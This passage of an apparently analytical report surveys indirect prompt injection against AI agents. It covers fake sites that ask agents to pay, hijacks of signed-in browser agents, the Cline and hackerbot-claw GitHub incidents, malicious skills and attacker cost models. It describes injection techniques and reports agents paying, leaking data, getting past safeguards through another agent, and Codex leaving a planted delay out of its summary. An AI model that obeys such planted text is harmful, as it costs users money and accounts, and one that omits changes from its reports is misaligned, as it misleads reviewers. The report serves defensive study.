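The second campaign Zscaler reported impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site included keywords aimed at people searching for DeBank's login page, and its metadata falsely named the real company as publisher. Hidden text contained instructions for AI models to treat the site as DeBank's verified home, rank it first, and not mention the part of its address that might reveal it was fake.

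Like the fake betting site that Unit 42 found, this page was designed to get a recommendation from an agent, and had nothing for the agent to buy. The recommendation could lead a person to enter login details or connect a cryptocurrency wallet.

### How 26 models handled the pages

Zscaler built its own agent and ran it on 26 language models. In the test with the fake documentation, the agent could browse the web and make payments with no spending limit, but no real money was at stake. In the test with the DeBank site, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the agent which addresses it could trust.

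| What the agent read | Models that failed |
|---|---|
| The fake documentation | 4 of 26 made the payment |
| The fake DeBank site alone | 1 of 26 trusted it |
| The fake site and other web sources, but not the real site | 1 of 26 trusted it |
| The fake site and the real one | None |

The four models that paid were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All have newer successors. Zscaler concludes that the tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they took place in a sandbox, and the company sells a product that detects these pages. The tests do show that the injection can work on some models once an agent has read it.

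Four out of 26 is a share of models, and the share of agents in use that would pay could be different. It could be large if a popular shopping agent ran on one of the four, or zero if nobody connected those models to a payment tool.

Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model. If it ran each one once, a model that pays one time in ten would have had a 90% chance of passing, so the 22 models that passed may be less safe than they look. The DeBank results also suggest that chance played a part. GPT-5.4 trusted the fake site only when it had other sources to compare, which should have made the task easier, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it only when it saw the site alone.

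A spending limit would reduce the damage, provided the agent can't change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps. A limit set by the bank or card company would be harder for an agent to raise, though a $3 request would probably still get through.

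### Other pages that ask for money

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten injections that the web-filtering vendor Forcepoint found on live sites in spring 2026. The company searched for common phrases, such as ones addressing "an LLM", and the ten are selected examples, so they can't show how common each type is. Two of them are meant to obtain money. One tells the agent to open a PayPal link, send $5,000 and confirm the purchase, and the other directs agents to a donation page on the payment service Stripe.

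Unit 42 had already reported the $5,000 instruction in March, and found it on two sites. It also found three more requests for money:

| What the agent should do | Found by | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a $3 licence for a bogus package | Zscaler | Fraud |
| Buy running shoes at a "discount" price of $45 | Unit 42, and on Zscaler's list of linked sites | Probably fraud, by the same person or group |
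| Send $5,000 through PayPal | Unit 42 and Forcepoint | Unclear, either fraud or a prank |
| Subscribe the user to a paid AI service | Unit 42 | Aggressive selling, or fraud |
| Donate through Stripe on a site offering 3D models | Unit 42 | Unclear, perhaps a real site asking for support |
| Donate through Stripe on another site | Forcepoint | Unclear, though Forcepoint calls it fraud |

The running-shoe page is more likely fraud than an experiment, because the site belongs to the same network as the fake documentation. Its hidden text does describe the purchase as part of a test that the agent will fail unless it buys at once, but this was probably a pretext to make the agent less cautious.

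Sewani considers the $5,000 instruction ready to use in an attack because it specifies an exact amount, a link and each step. But a prankster could easily have written the same thing. The PayPal account shares its name with one of the two sites carrying the instruction, which would be careless for a thief expecting complaints, and few people would let an agent send $5,000 without approval. If an agent did obey, its user would lose the money whatever the writer's motive.

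Most of Forcepoint's other finds look less like crime. One tells the AI not to discuss the page and suggests a poem about corn instead. Another asks it to credit the site's author, recommend the author's consulting services and repeatedly mention cows. A third asks for a secret API key, which gives access to an online service, but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". Hacking contests often use that name for the hidden answer, so the page may be part of a puzzle. A command to delete files is more worrying, but it would affect only agents that can run commands. Sewani suggests that one widely copied text may be a probe for vulnerable AI systems before a more serious attack, though casual copying could also explain it.

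The three companies' lists overlap, but together they include about 15 different sites that ask agents for money, run by perhaps five people or groups. The companies published only examples of what they had found, so the real number is probably higher. But payment requests don't seem to be a large share of injections. They weren't among the three most common aims in Unit 42's data, so they made up at most 9.5% of it.

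None of the three reports identifies an agent that paid. The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake documentation page had received money, but in larger amounts than the requested payment, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier scams. Card and PayPal payments would not appear in any public record. Even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't prove that an agent had made it, because the payment instructions in the fake documentation were also meant for people.

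### From a Reddit comment to the user's email

A payment page can take only what the agent can spend, but instructions read by an agent in a signed-in browser could give an attacker access to much more. Brave demonstrated this in August 2025 on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Brave had a commercial interest in the result because it makes a competing browser with its own AI features.

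Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine* describes a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit post. Hidden instructions in one of the comments led the agent to open the user's Perplexity account page, copy the email address, request a one-time login code and go to the user's Gmail, where the code would arrive. Quartz reported a later Brave test in which instructions hidden in an image got Comet to send the user's email address to an outside server without asking for approval.

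Browsers normally enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops a Reddit page from reading what is in a Gmail tab, even when both are open. A browser agent can read both because its user wants help with both. It can also carry text from one to the other and act on each site with the user's login. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains that the agent works across all signed-in tabs, so instructions on an untrusted page can lead to actions on any of those sites.

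An inbox is particularly valuable to attackers because other services send login codes and password resets there. An agent that can read email may therefore be able to get into accounts the user isn't signed in to. Futurism quotes Brave's warning that someone signed in to a bank or email account could lose money or private data just by having an agent summarise a Reddit post.

A page that tricks an agent for one user should also work on the agent's other users, at least until the developer changes the agent. The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026) describes how the security company Guardio automated the writing of a phishing page. Comet's running commentary revealed what it treated as suspicious, and Guardio's software used this feedback to revise the page until the scam worked, in less than four minutes. An attacker can test the page privately,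 so the developer may see nothing unusual before the attack.

The security company Trail of Bits also attacked Comet. It demonstrated four ways to get private information out of services such as Gmail when a user asked Comet to summarise a page the attacker controlled.

### Zenity's attacks on five products

Zenity, the agent security company that commissioned one of the surveys mentioned earlier, presented a wider set of demonstrations at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. It reported more than 20 security issues in AI browsers and extensions from five developers, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*. The table below lists some results from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* and news reports.

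| Product | Where the attack began | What researchers got the agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | A comment on X | Message all the user's WhatsApp contacts; order goods from Amazon |
| Claude in Chrome | An email | Copy Gmail messages, share the user's Google Drive, take over Slack and X accounts |
| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation | Send out local files; take over a 1Password account |
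| Gemini in Chrome | Planted browser history | Delete servers in the user's Amazon cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge | Planted browser history | Leak the user's real browsing history |

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The linked page had hidden instructions that directed the agent to the user's open WhatsApp session. Atlas then messaged every contact asking them to sign up, so the attack could spread from one person to the next. The researchers made the planted instructions look like part of the user's request and told the agent that it was in a test environment with fake users, a pretext similar to the one on the running-shoe page.

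Atlas filled a basket on Amazon and changed the delivery address, but a safeguard stopped it from placing the order. The researchers then had it ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which placed the order without any injection or persuasion. OpenAI's restrictions covered Atlas's own actions but not its requests to other agents, and this request reached Rufus as a signed-in customer's request.

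Other safeguards also failed. Zenity says its attack on Claude worked even in the mode where Claude is meant to ask before acting. Perplexity blocked Comet from opening local files, but Zenity got around the block twice. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a Salt Labs test in which the agent Manus ran code hidden in an email and warned its owner only afterwards. Manus's developer has since fixed the flaw.

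SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* says Google was the only AI company to patch every flaw Zenity reported to it, and that it paid a $1,000 reward. Some of the others said they couldn't reproduce certain flaws, already knew about them or didn't think they were worth fixing. Anthropic classified the Claude findings as "informative", a label companies generally give to reports they don't plan to treat as vulnerabilities.

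OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report in January 2026. It later said that updates earlier in the year had strengthened Atlas and that the same protections covered browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. However, SecurityWeek described the Atlas and Claude findings as unpatched in August. OpenAI had already decided to discontinue Atlas on 9 August and move its browsing features to the app and a Chrome extension, so discontinuing Atlas didn't remove the risk. In December 2025, OpenAI had written that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, as Fortune (2025) reported.

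It is hard to tell which product was safest. Gulf News reports that the researchers thought Atlas had the strongest protections, while SC Media says only Gemini in Chrome did well. Both could be right if they are referring to different attacks. Zenity's demonstrations show that an attack was possible, but they give no success rates for comparing the products.

### Confirmed losses

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an injection on a web page making someone's agent send money or hijack their accounts. Two large cryptocurrency losses come close but don't match that description.

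In May 2026 an attacker took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital token that enabled transfers, then used a coded message to get the AI to authorise one. Bankr, the service behind the wallet, says about 80% of the money has been returned. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) lists the theft as a case of actual harm. It shows that an AI agent can lose real money because of a stranger's text. But the attacker wrote to the agent on X instead of planting text on a page for it to find, so the case is closer to direct injection.

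The larger loss, about $2.1 million, followed a bad recommendation from ChatGPT. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reports that someone asked ChatGPT in June where to exchange a cryptocurrency token, received a link to a phishing site, and approved unlimited access to their tokens. The fake DeBank site could cause the same kind of harm, but nobody has shown that this case involved an injection. Ordinary search manipulation could have put the site in ChatGPT's answer. The agent also made no payment, because the user signed the approval.

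The lack of confirmed victims is weaker evidence of safety for small payments than for large ones. Someone who lost $5,000 would probably complain and investigate, but someone whose coding agent spent $3 on a licence might never notice. Even a person who disputed the $3 charge might not know that hidden text had caused it. Stripe and PayPal could look for payments to the accounts named in these injections, but neither seems to have published a count.

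Fraudsters may also have had few agents to steal from. Gulf News says people have been slow to adopt AI browsers, partly because the agents are slow. If few visitors to a page have an agent that can pay, a fraudster might do better with an ordinary fake shop. The people behind the bogus package targeted both groups, asking humans and agents for money on the same page.

### Do greater privileges attract more injections?

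Sewani writes that the impact of an injection grows with the AI's privileges. On this view, a browser AI that can only summarise is low-risk, while one that can send email, run commands or make payments is a "high-impact target". This could mean that each successful attack costs more, or that attackers send such agents more injections. A simple formula separates the two:

expected loss = injections read × compliance rate × average loss per injection obeyed

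Privileges clearly affect the last term. Suppose two agents each read one payment request a year and follow 2% of such requests. An agent without any means of payment loses nothing. One that can pay loses an average of 6 cents a year if the request is for $3, or $100 if it is for $5,000. Their exposure and compliance rates are the same. (These figures are invented, and a real agent would probably be warier of the larger request.)

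There is less evidence that attackers seek out such agents. Some injections make sense only for an agent with particular privileges, and the network of sites that Zscaler found shows that at least one attacker is writing injections for agents that can pay. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks, so they may soon become more common. But such attacks still appear to be a small share of the injections on the web, where nonsense and anti-scraping instructions are much more common.

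A web page also presents the same hidden text to agents that can pay and agents that only summarise, and its author usually can't tell which kind is visiting. In a survey by the security company Menlo, cited by TechRadar, 20% of consumers had given agents access to financial accounts and 36% to email. If those shares applied to visitors to a fraudulent page, most of the agents would have no access to financial accounts, but the attacker would lose little because each extra visit costs almost nothing to serve.

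Researchers at the University of Washington found that browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. They ran a successful attack on Atlas, in which a website stole information from another site embedded in it, and found that the conditions for similar attacks existed in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. These findings support Sewani's claim about impact and suggest that limiting permissions can also make an attack harder to carry out, but they don't measure how often attackers try.

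Privileges can still raise exposure indirectly, because an agent that is allowed to act in an account can usually read it too. In the first section's invented example, access to email and shared documents quadrupled the office assistant's exposure, although no attacker had singled it out. A browser agent signed in to Gmail, a calendar and X reads messages, invitations and comments that strangers can write. Zenity's attacks on Claude, Comet and Atlas began in those three places.

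## Coding agents: instructions in issues, packages and documentation

Coding agents write, test and review software, and much of what they read comes from strangers. On GitHub, anyone with a free account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project, propose a change to its code in a pull request, or comment on either. A coding agent may also read skills (add-on instructions for particular tasks) and the documentation of the packages it installs.

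Attackers have good reasons to target coding agents, which can often run commands and often work in environments that contain access keys. A compromise can also spread, because someone who steals the key a project uses to publish new versions can reach everyone who installs the software. These agents are also easy to study, because many projects publish the settings of their GitHub agents, including who can start them and which tools they have. By contrast, the scammer who put 24 injection attempts in one advertisement had to guess what the ad checker would read.

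### The Cline release

Cline is a popular open-source coding tool. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a Claude-based agent to sort new issues and give a first response. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands. The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published Cline's nightly test versions, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing keys.

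The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. His blog post *Clinejection* lists four further attempts to contact Cline. The company removed the agent on 9 February, within 30 minutes of Khan publishing the details. It also replaced its keys but deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which developers install packages. On 17 February somebody used the key that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

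That version stayed up for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports the same number of developer systems, which is probably too high, since one machine can download a package several times. Cline says OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the release contained no malicious code. Cline's editor extensions, which Khan had worried about most because millions of developers use them, were unaffected.

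The evidence that the break-in began with an injection is good but circumstantial. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces it to a GitHub issue with an injection in its title. Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public. The day after publishing, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold working Cline keys. If the attacker did get in through the injection, this is the best-documented case of a real attacker completing all four steps, from placing an injection to causing harm. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose to install something harmless.

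Cline has since stopped using AI triage. It says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access, and it no longer uses long-lived npm keys.

### A bot that mostly used older methods

Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked two Datadog projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Datadog's report *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, counts 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories (project folders on GitHub) between 27 February and 2 March.

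*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written for StepSecurity, describes an AI bot's attacks on seven targets. StepSecurity sells protection for GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that test and publish software. In six of the attacks, the bot used conventional mistakes rather than prompt injection, such as a workflow that ran code from a stranger's pull request. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Without prompt injection, the bot stole a key, took over the repository and deleted years of releases.

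The bot tried prompt injection on two projects. At Ambient Code, it submitted two pull requests that rewrote the project's file of standing instructions for Claude, so that the AI reviewer would read the attacker's instructions as the project's own. Any GitHub user could start the reviewer. At Datadog, it opened two issues with instructions for the triage agent to relabel every open issue and edit a file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude detected all four attempts and did not follow the instructions. Ambient Code later disabled its workflow.

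The agents' limited permissions also deserve credit, although Sharma calls Claude's detection the only defence that held. Ambient Code's reviewer could not edit files, and Datadog's triage agent had no access to sensitive keys. One of the bot's conventional attacks succeeded at Datadog, but the company's rules stopped it from changing the main code.

The campaign also targeted developers' own machines. Pillar Security found a 2,000-word prompt meant to make local coding assistants steal passwords and security keys, according to Hackread's *AI Bot Hackerbot-Claw Targets Microsoft, DataDog and CNCF GitHub Repos*. Pillar reports that the campaign is over and that the affected projects have fixed their flaws.

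Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, has seen other attempts against several vendors' agents. In one, a stranger disguised malicious instructions as a feature request, and an AI bot followed them and added code to a documentation page. The code would have stolen visitors' login sessions if the project had accepted the change and published the page. The project was only a copy of a larger project's repository, and Microsoft thinks the attacker was using it for practice.

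### Why an automatic trigger matters

A developer who starts a coding agent by hand chooses which issues it reads, but a triage agent that starts automatically reads every new issue, usually before anyone at the project has looked at it. Datadog's agent started within about a minute of each planted issue being opened.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gives an agent one issue in 50. An attacker who plants an injection in one issue then has a 2% chance of reaching the agent. To have an even chance of the agent reading at least one, the attacker would need to plant injections in 35 issues (1 − 0.98^35 is about 51%), and 35 odd bug reports would probably attract attention. If the agent runs on every issue, the attacker needs to plant only one, and can try again immediately if it fails. At Datadog, hackerbot-claw tried again 14 minutes after its first attempt.

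The trigger guarantees only that the agent reads the injection, not that it obeys.

Many projects have such agents. Hamsen and colleagues report more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's GitHub add-on for Claude. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI agents and confirmed 496 flaws that an outsider could exploit. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-related add-ons they studied had a setting for who may start them. Other projects evidently missed warnings, as Cline did. The researchers reported 187 of the flaws to maintainers and heard back about 26, of which 24 were accepted or fixed.

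Letting only project members trigger a triage agent would keep strangers from reaching it, but the agent's job is to handle strangers' reports. Limiting its privileges interferes less with that job. Nakibly and Babo recommend that an agent that labels issues have no secrets and no power to change code. Microsoft similarly advises that a workflow should never combine three things: reading untrusted text, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

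Hand-started agents have a different weakness. They often run with all of the developer's access. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a test in which Mozilla researchers prepared a repository with ordinary-looking setup instructions and no malicious code. A coding agent such as Claude Code follows the instructions, runs into an error, and runs the suggested fix, which fetches a program that gives the attacker control of the machine. Like the fake documentation site that sold licence keys, this attack exploits an agent's readiness to clear errors. The attacker still has to get a developer to choose that repository.

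### Forty-three attacks in 143 million items

The only large count of attacks on GitHub comes from Nakibly and Babo. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers, and confirmed 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. Reading the text by hand made a great difference. An AI classifier had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and only 32 of those survived the check. (The other 11 attacks were among items that the classifier had put in a milder category.)

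The researchers searched all 95 million public issues and pull requests opened on GitHub from June to September 2026 and found 32 attacks. One account posted 11 of them on a single day. The other 21 average about five a month.

| What the attacker wanted | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets such as access keys | 19 | A bug report that tells the agent to send its key to an outside server |
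| Use of the agent for a side job | 16 | Bait issues that require any agent working on them to promote the account's other projects |
| A false verdict | 8 | A fake note saying that the project has already approved the issue |

One side job involved a small Discord game bot whose owner uses a coding agent to build features players request. A player asked for a new command and added that it should secretly give the player a million points.

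The average rate is a poor guide to the risk for any particular project, because attackers concentrate on a few. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were on projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 24 addressed an agent that the project itself runs, usually for triage. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, received four between March and August. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and about 7,300 numbers separate the first of those attacks from the last. That is roughly one attack per 2,000 items, more than a thousand times the average for GitHub. This estimate is on the high side because the period begins and ends with an attack, but Gemini CLI's triage agent is clearly attacked more often than an unknown project's agent would be.

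It is harder to say how many of the 43 were meant to do harm. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several were on projects that pay for reports of flaws. The typical account was almost three years old. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and a victim can't tell a researcher's test from a malicious attack.

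The count also misses a lot. It covers only hidden text, so it excludes injections in visible titles and descriptions, including the year's two best-documented cases. The issue that apparently led to the Cline breach had its injection in the title, and hackerbot-claw's text at Datadog was also visible. For comments, and for everything before June, the researchers relied on an archive that by August held only about 2% of new issues.

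Attacks in documentation also seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo checked the README files (a project's front-page documentation) of two million popular repositories and found four attacks, consisting of two texts that each appeared twice. They found none in 250,000 newly created repositories. One text told AI readers to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the other told coding agents to carry out a long series of steps without asking the user. A project's maintainers write its README, so an attack there usually requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's users.

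In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, including some in issues that the project had closed. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could read an attack months after it was posted.

### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo also gave the 43 attacks to five current models, each acting as the kind of agent the attacker was targeting, with tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. Four of the models followed none of the attacks. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, followed eight (19%), seven of which were aimed at triage agents. This matters because a small, cheap model is the natural choice for triage, which runs on every issue.

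Each model faced each attack only once, and a real project's safeguards might have made the results better or worse. Resistance also had a drawback, because Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and an attacker who only wanted to stop a project's triage might have succeeded.

When the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the issue, no model carried out an attack. But many projects can't remove all such text because they use it to coordinate their own agents. This practice grew fivefold between June and September relative to the number of new issues and pull requests. Attackers could exploit it, since anyone who can comment can type the same markers. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval or a skipped check, but they found no attack that copied one. They suggest removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it.

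### Malicious skills

Nobody seems to have published a similar count of injections in package registries, but several counts of malicious skills exist. A skill usually consists of written instructions and sometimes scripts, and an agent that loads one treats it as something its user chose. Many of the counts cover ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, which is the agent the Cline attacker installed.

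*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent count, based on automated analysis, test runs and manual checks. It also quotes earlier figures from the security companies Snyk and Koi Security. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *MalSkills* (2026) cover wider collections.

| Count | Where | Skills | Malicious | Share |
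|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two collections drawn from GitHub | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The highest share is about 75 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from where the researchers looked, because a large campaign of malicious uploads hit ClawHub in early 2026. Differences in method also contribute. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it did something suspicious in a test run and two reviewers then confirmed it. Snyk's figure counts copies of the same skill separately. It is also incomplete, because the researchers did not have time to review every skill they had flagged (*Technical Report*, 2026).

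The share of skills found to be malicious can also depend on when they were counted. *SKILLLITE* (2026) quotes Cisco as saying that the campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub, which implies a registry of about 4,000. Zhao and colleagues cite reports of 824 malicious skills when the registry had passed 10,700, which is under 8%.

These are counts of uploads, and one person can upload hundreds. A single actor was behind 54% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. An agent reads a skill only after somebody installs it, so estimating exposure from these shares requires download figures.

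Some malicious skills are ordinary malware rather than prompt injections, such as a skill with a script that steals passwords. Liu and colleagues found two main types of malicious skill, one that steals data through code and one that manipulates the agent through written instructions. A skill of one type was less likely to show signs of the other.

Some skills do harm only when their instructions and scripts work together. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation-editing skill that tells the agent to back up every finished file with a script, which sends the file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine, and many legitimate scripts also send files. This skill may have been a test, though. The server's address includes "skillject", and *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, cites a research project of that name on creating such skills.

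The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but screening hasn't kept others out. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to check for them.

### Demonstrations and the vendors' replies

Researchers have demonstrated many more attacks than anyone has seen in the wild. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven attack scenarios on workflows from four AI providers, using temporary repositories on GitHub itself. Others have reported specific flaws to vendors, including Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University (Techzine, *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*) and Novee Security (SC Media, *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*). Microsoft found a way to extract keys from Anthropic's GitHub add-on.

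| Researchers | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and Johns Hopkins | Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic rated the flaw critical |
| Guan and Johns Hopkins | Gemini CLI Action | Google paid $1,337 |
| Guan and Johns Hopkins | GitHub Copilot Agent | GitHub first called it a known limitation of the design, then paid $500 |
| Microsoft | Claude Code Action | Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files within six days |
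| Novee Security | Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex | The vendors issued fixes |

In the Copilot attack, unlike the other two in Guan's set, a person had to assign the planted issue to the agent. That person would not have seen the instruction because it was in hidden text. In March 2026 GitHub published plans to restrict which secrets a workflow can use and which outside addresses it can contact. These restrictions would limit the damage whichever model the agent used.

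A vendor's fix does not reach every project. Novee found more than 100 public repositories with set-ups similar to the ones it had attacked, and their owners have to change the settings themselves. Vendors can also be targets. The Next Web describes a flaw in the repository for Anthropic's GitHub add-on that could have let an attacker pass malicious code to every project using the add-on.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious package, once installed, wrote a file of instructions for OpenAI's Codex. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the delay out of its summary of the changes. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk, because a malicious package can already run code on the machine. The attacker does gain no further access, but the delay would remain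 in the developer's code after the package was gone, and a reviewer who relied on the agent's summary would not know to look for it.

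## How attackers choose: one victim, one kind of agent, or any agent

Someone planning to attack a coding agent on GitHub can often look up who may start it and which tools it has. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page has little idea which agents will visit. In both cases, the attack pays only if its expected gain is positive:

expected gain = (agents reached × chance of reading × compliance rate × value per success) − cost of writing, placing and being caught

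An injection reaches the agents that open the page or receive the message. Some never read it, because their software strips out hidden text or a filter blocks the message first. The attacker's expected cost of being caught is the penalty times its probability, so a 10% chance of losing a $200 hosting account adds $20 to the cost of the attack.

The formula describes fraud better than protest, because a site owner who adds a line to annoy scrapers isn't after money and spends only a minute on it. Google thinks serious attackers do weigh costs against benefits. It adds that even compromised AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. That is changing because agents are getting better at carrying out tasks, including malicious ones.

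### A web page and an email

Suppose a fraudster can either put up a web page that asks any visiting agent for $3 or write an email aimed at one finance director's AI assistant. The numbers in this example are invented, except that one in five of the agents that obey the page can pay. That matches the share of consumers in Menlo's survey who had given agents access to financial accounts. Each agent that obeys the page is therefore worth an average of 60 cents to the fraudster.

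| | Web page for any agent | Email for one assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | 50,000 | 1 |
| Chance of reading | 40% | 50% |
| Compliance rate | 1% | 2% |
| Average value per success | $0.60 | $100,000 |
| Expected takings | $120 | $1,000 |
| Cost of writing, placing and being caught | $50 | $2,000 |
| Expected gain | $70 | −$1,000 |

The fraudster would make a small profit from the page but lose a lot on the emails. Each email has a 1% chance of working, so the fraudster would spend about $200,000 on emails for every one that brings in $100,000.

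The email would be a better choice than the page if it cost less than $930, if the assistant's compliance rate rose above about 4.1%, or if the victim were worth more than $207,000. The fraudster might reach that compliance rate by testing the wording on a copy of the same assistant.

The fraudster could also use a class-aimed injection, which targets everyone who uses the same assistant. Much of the $2,000 is probably spent on learning how the assistant works, and that knowledge applies to all its users. Suppose the fraudster skips the research on the finance director and sends a more general email to 1,000 users. If half the assistants read it, 1% of those obey, and each success is worth $500, the fraudster takes in $2,500. Even if the greater risk of being noticed keeps the total cost at $2,000, the fraudster gains $500, which is more than either alternative yields in this example.

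### Costs that grow with each victim

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) why most internet users escape harm even though many neglect basic precautions. He found an explanation in the attackers' costs. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, while a non-scalable attack takes effort for every victim. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley writes C(N) for the cost of attacking N users. For a scalable attack, C(2N) is far smaller than 2 × C(N), while for a non-scalable attack, C(N) grows in proportion to N.

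In one of Herley's comparisons, an attacker can spend $2,800 on either 350 million emails or individual attacks on 386 users. To earn the same total from the individual attacks, the attacker has to make about 900,000 times as much per user, on average, as per email.

A targeted attacker therefore needs victims of unusually high value and must be able to recognise them. Wealth is concentrated enough to provide such victims. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, so an attacker seeking wealth ignores nearly everyone.

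Targeting can be very profitable with the right victims. eWeek's *Spear Phishing More Profitable Than Mass Spam for Cyber-Criminals* reports a comparison by the technology company Cisco from the same period. A million ordinary phishing emails caught eight people at $2,000 each, for a profit of $14,000 after costs. A thousand targeted emails caught two people at $80,000 each. The targeted campaign would be more profitable as long as it cost less than $146,000.

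Recognising profitable victims is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. Herley shows that the attacker then needs a visible sign about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among other people (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among those without it. Attackers also face a circular problem, because they need a large collection of past victims to learn which signs identify new ones.

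GitHub comes unusually close to meeting Herley's conditions. A few projects are far more valuable than the rest, and their agents' settings are often public. This is consistent with Nakibly and Babo's finding that 19 of the 43 attacks they confirmed on GitHub were aimed at projects run by six well-known organisations. Email meets the conditions only partly. A company's website may name its finance director, but it rarely shows which assistant reads the director's email or what that assistant can open.

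Getting access is also not the same as getting money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley argues that the supply of accomplices limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Agents don't remove the difficulty. Consumers in Menlo's survey were nearly twice as likely to have given agents access to email as to financial accounts, but an attacker who obtains somebody's email still has to find a way to profit from it. (The survey counts people, not visits by agents, so it is only a rough guide to what a malicious page would meet.)

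One weakness of mass attacks is that defenders notice them. Most injections on the web reuse a few templates, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that a defence aimed at those templates could stop most of the injections they saw.

Herley also argues that if an attack really took no money or effort, attackers would use it on everyone all the time. Adding hidden text to a page takes almost none, yet only about eight pages per million contain a detectable injection. Most site owners have probably never thought of adding one, but the low rate also suggests that those who have don't expect to gain much.

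### What AI-written attacks change

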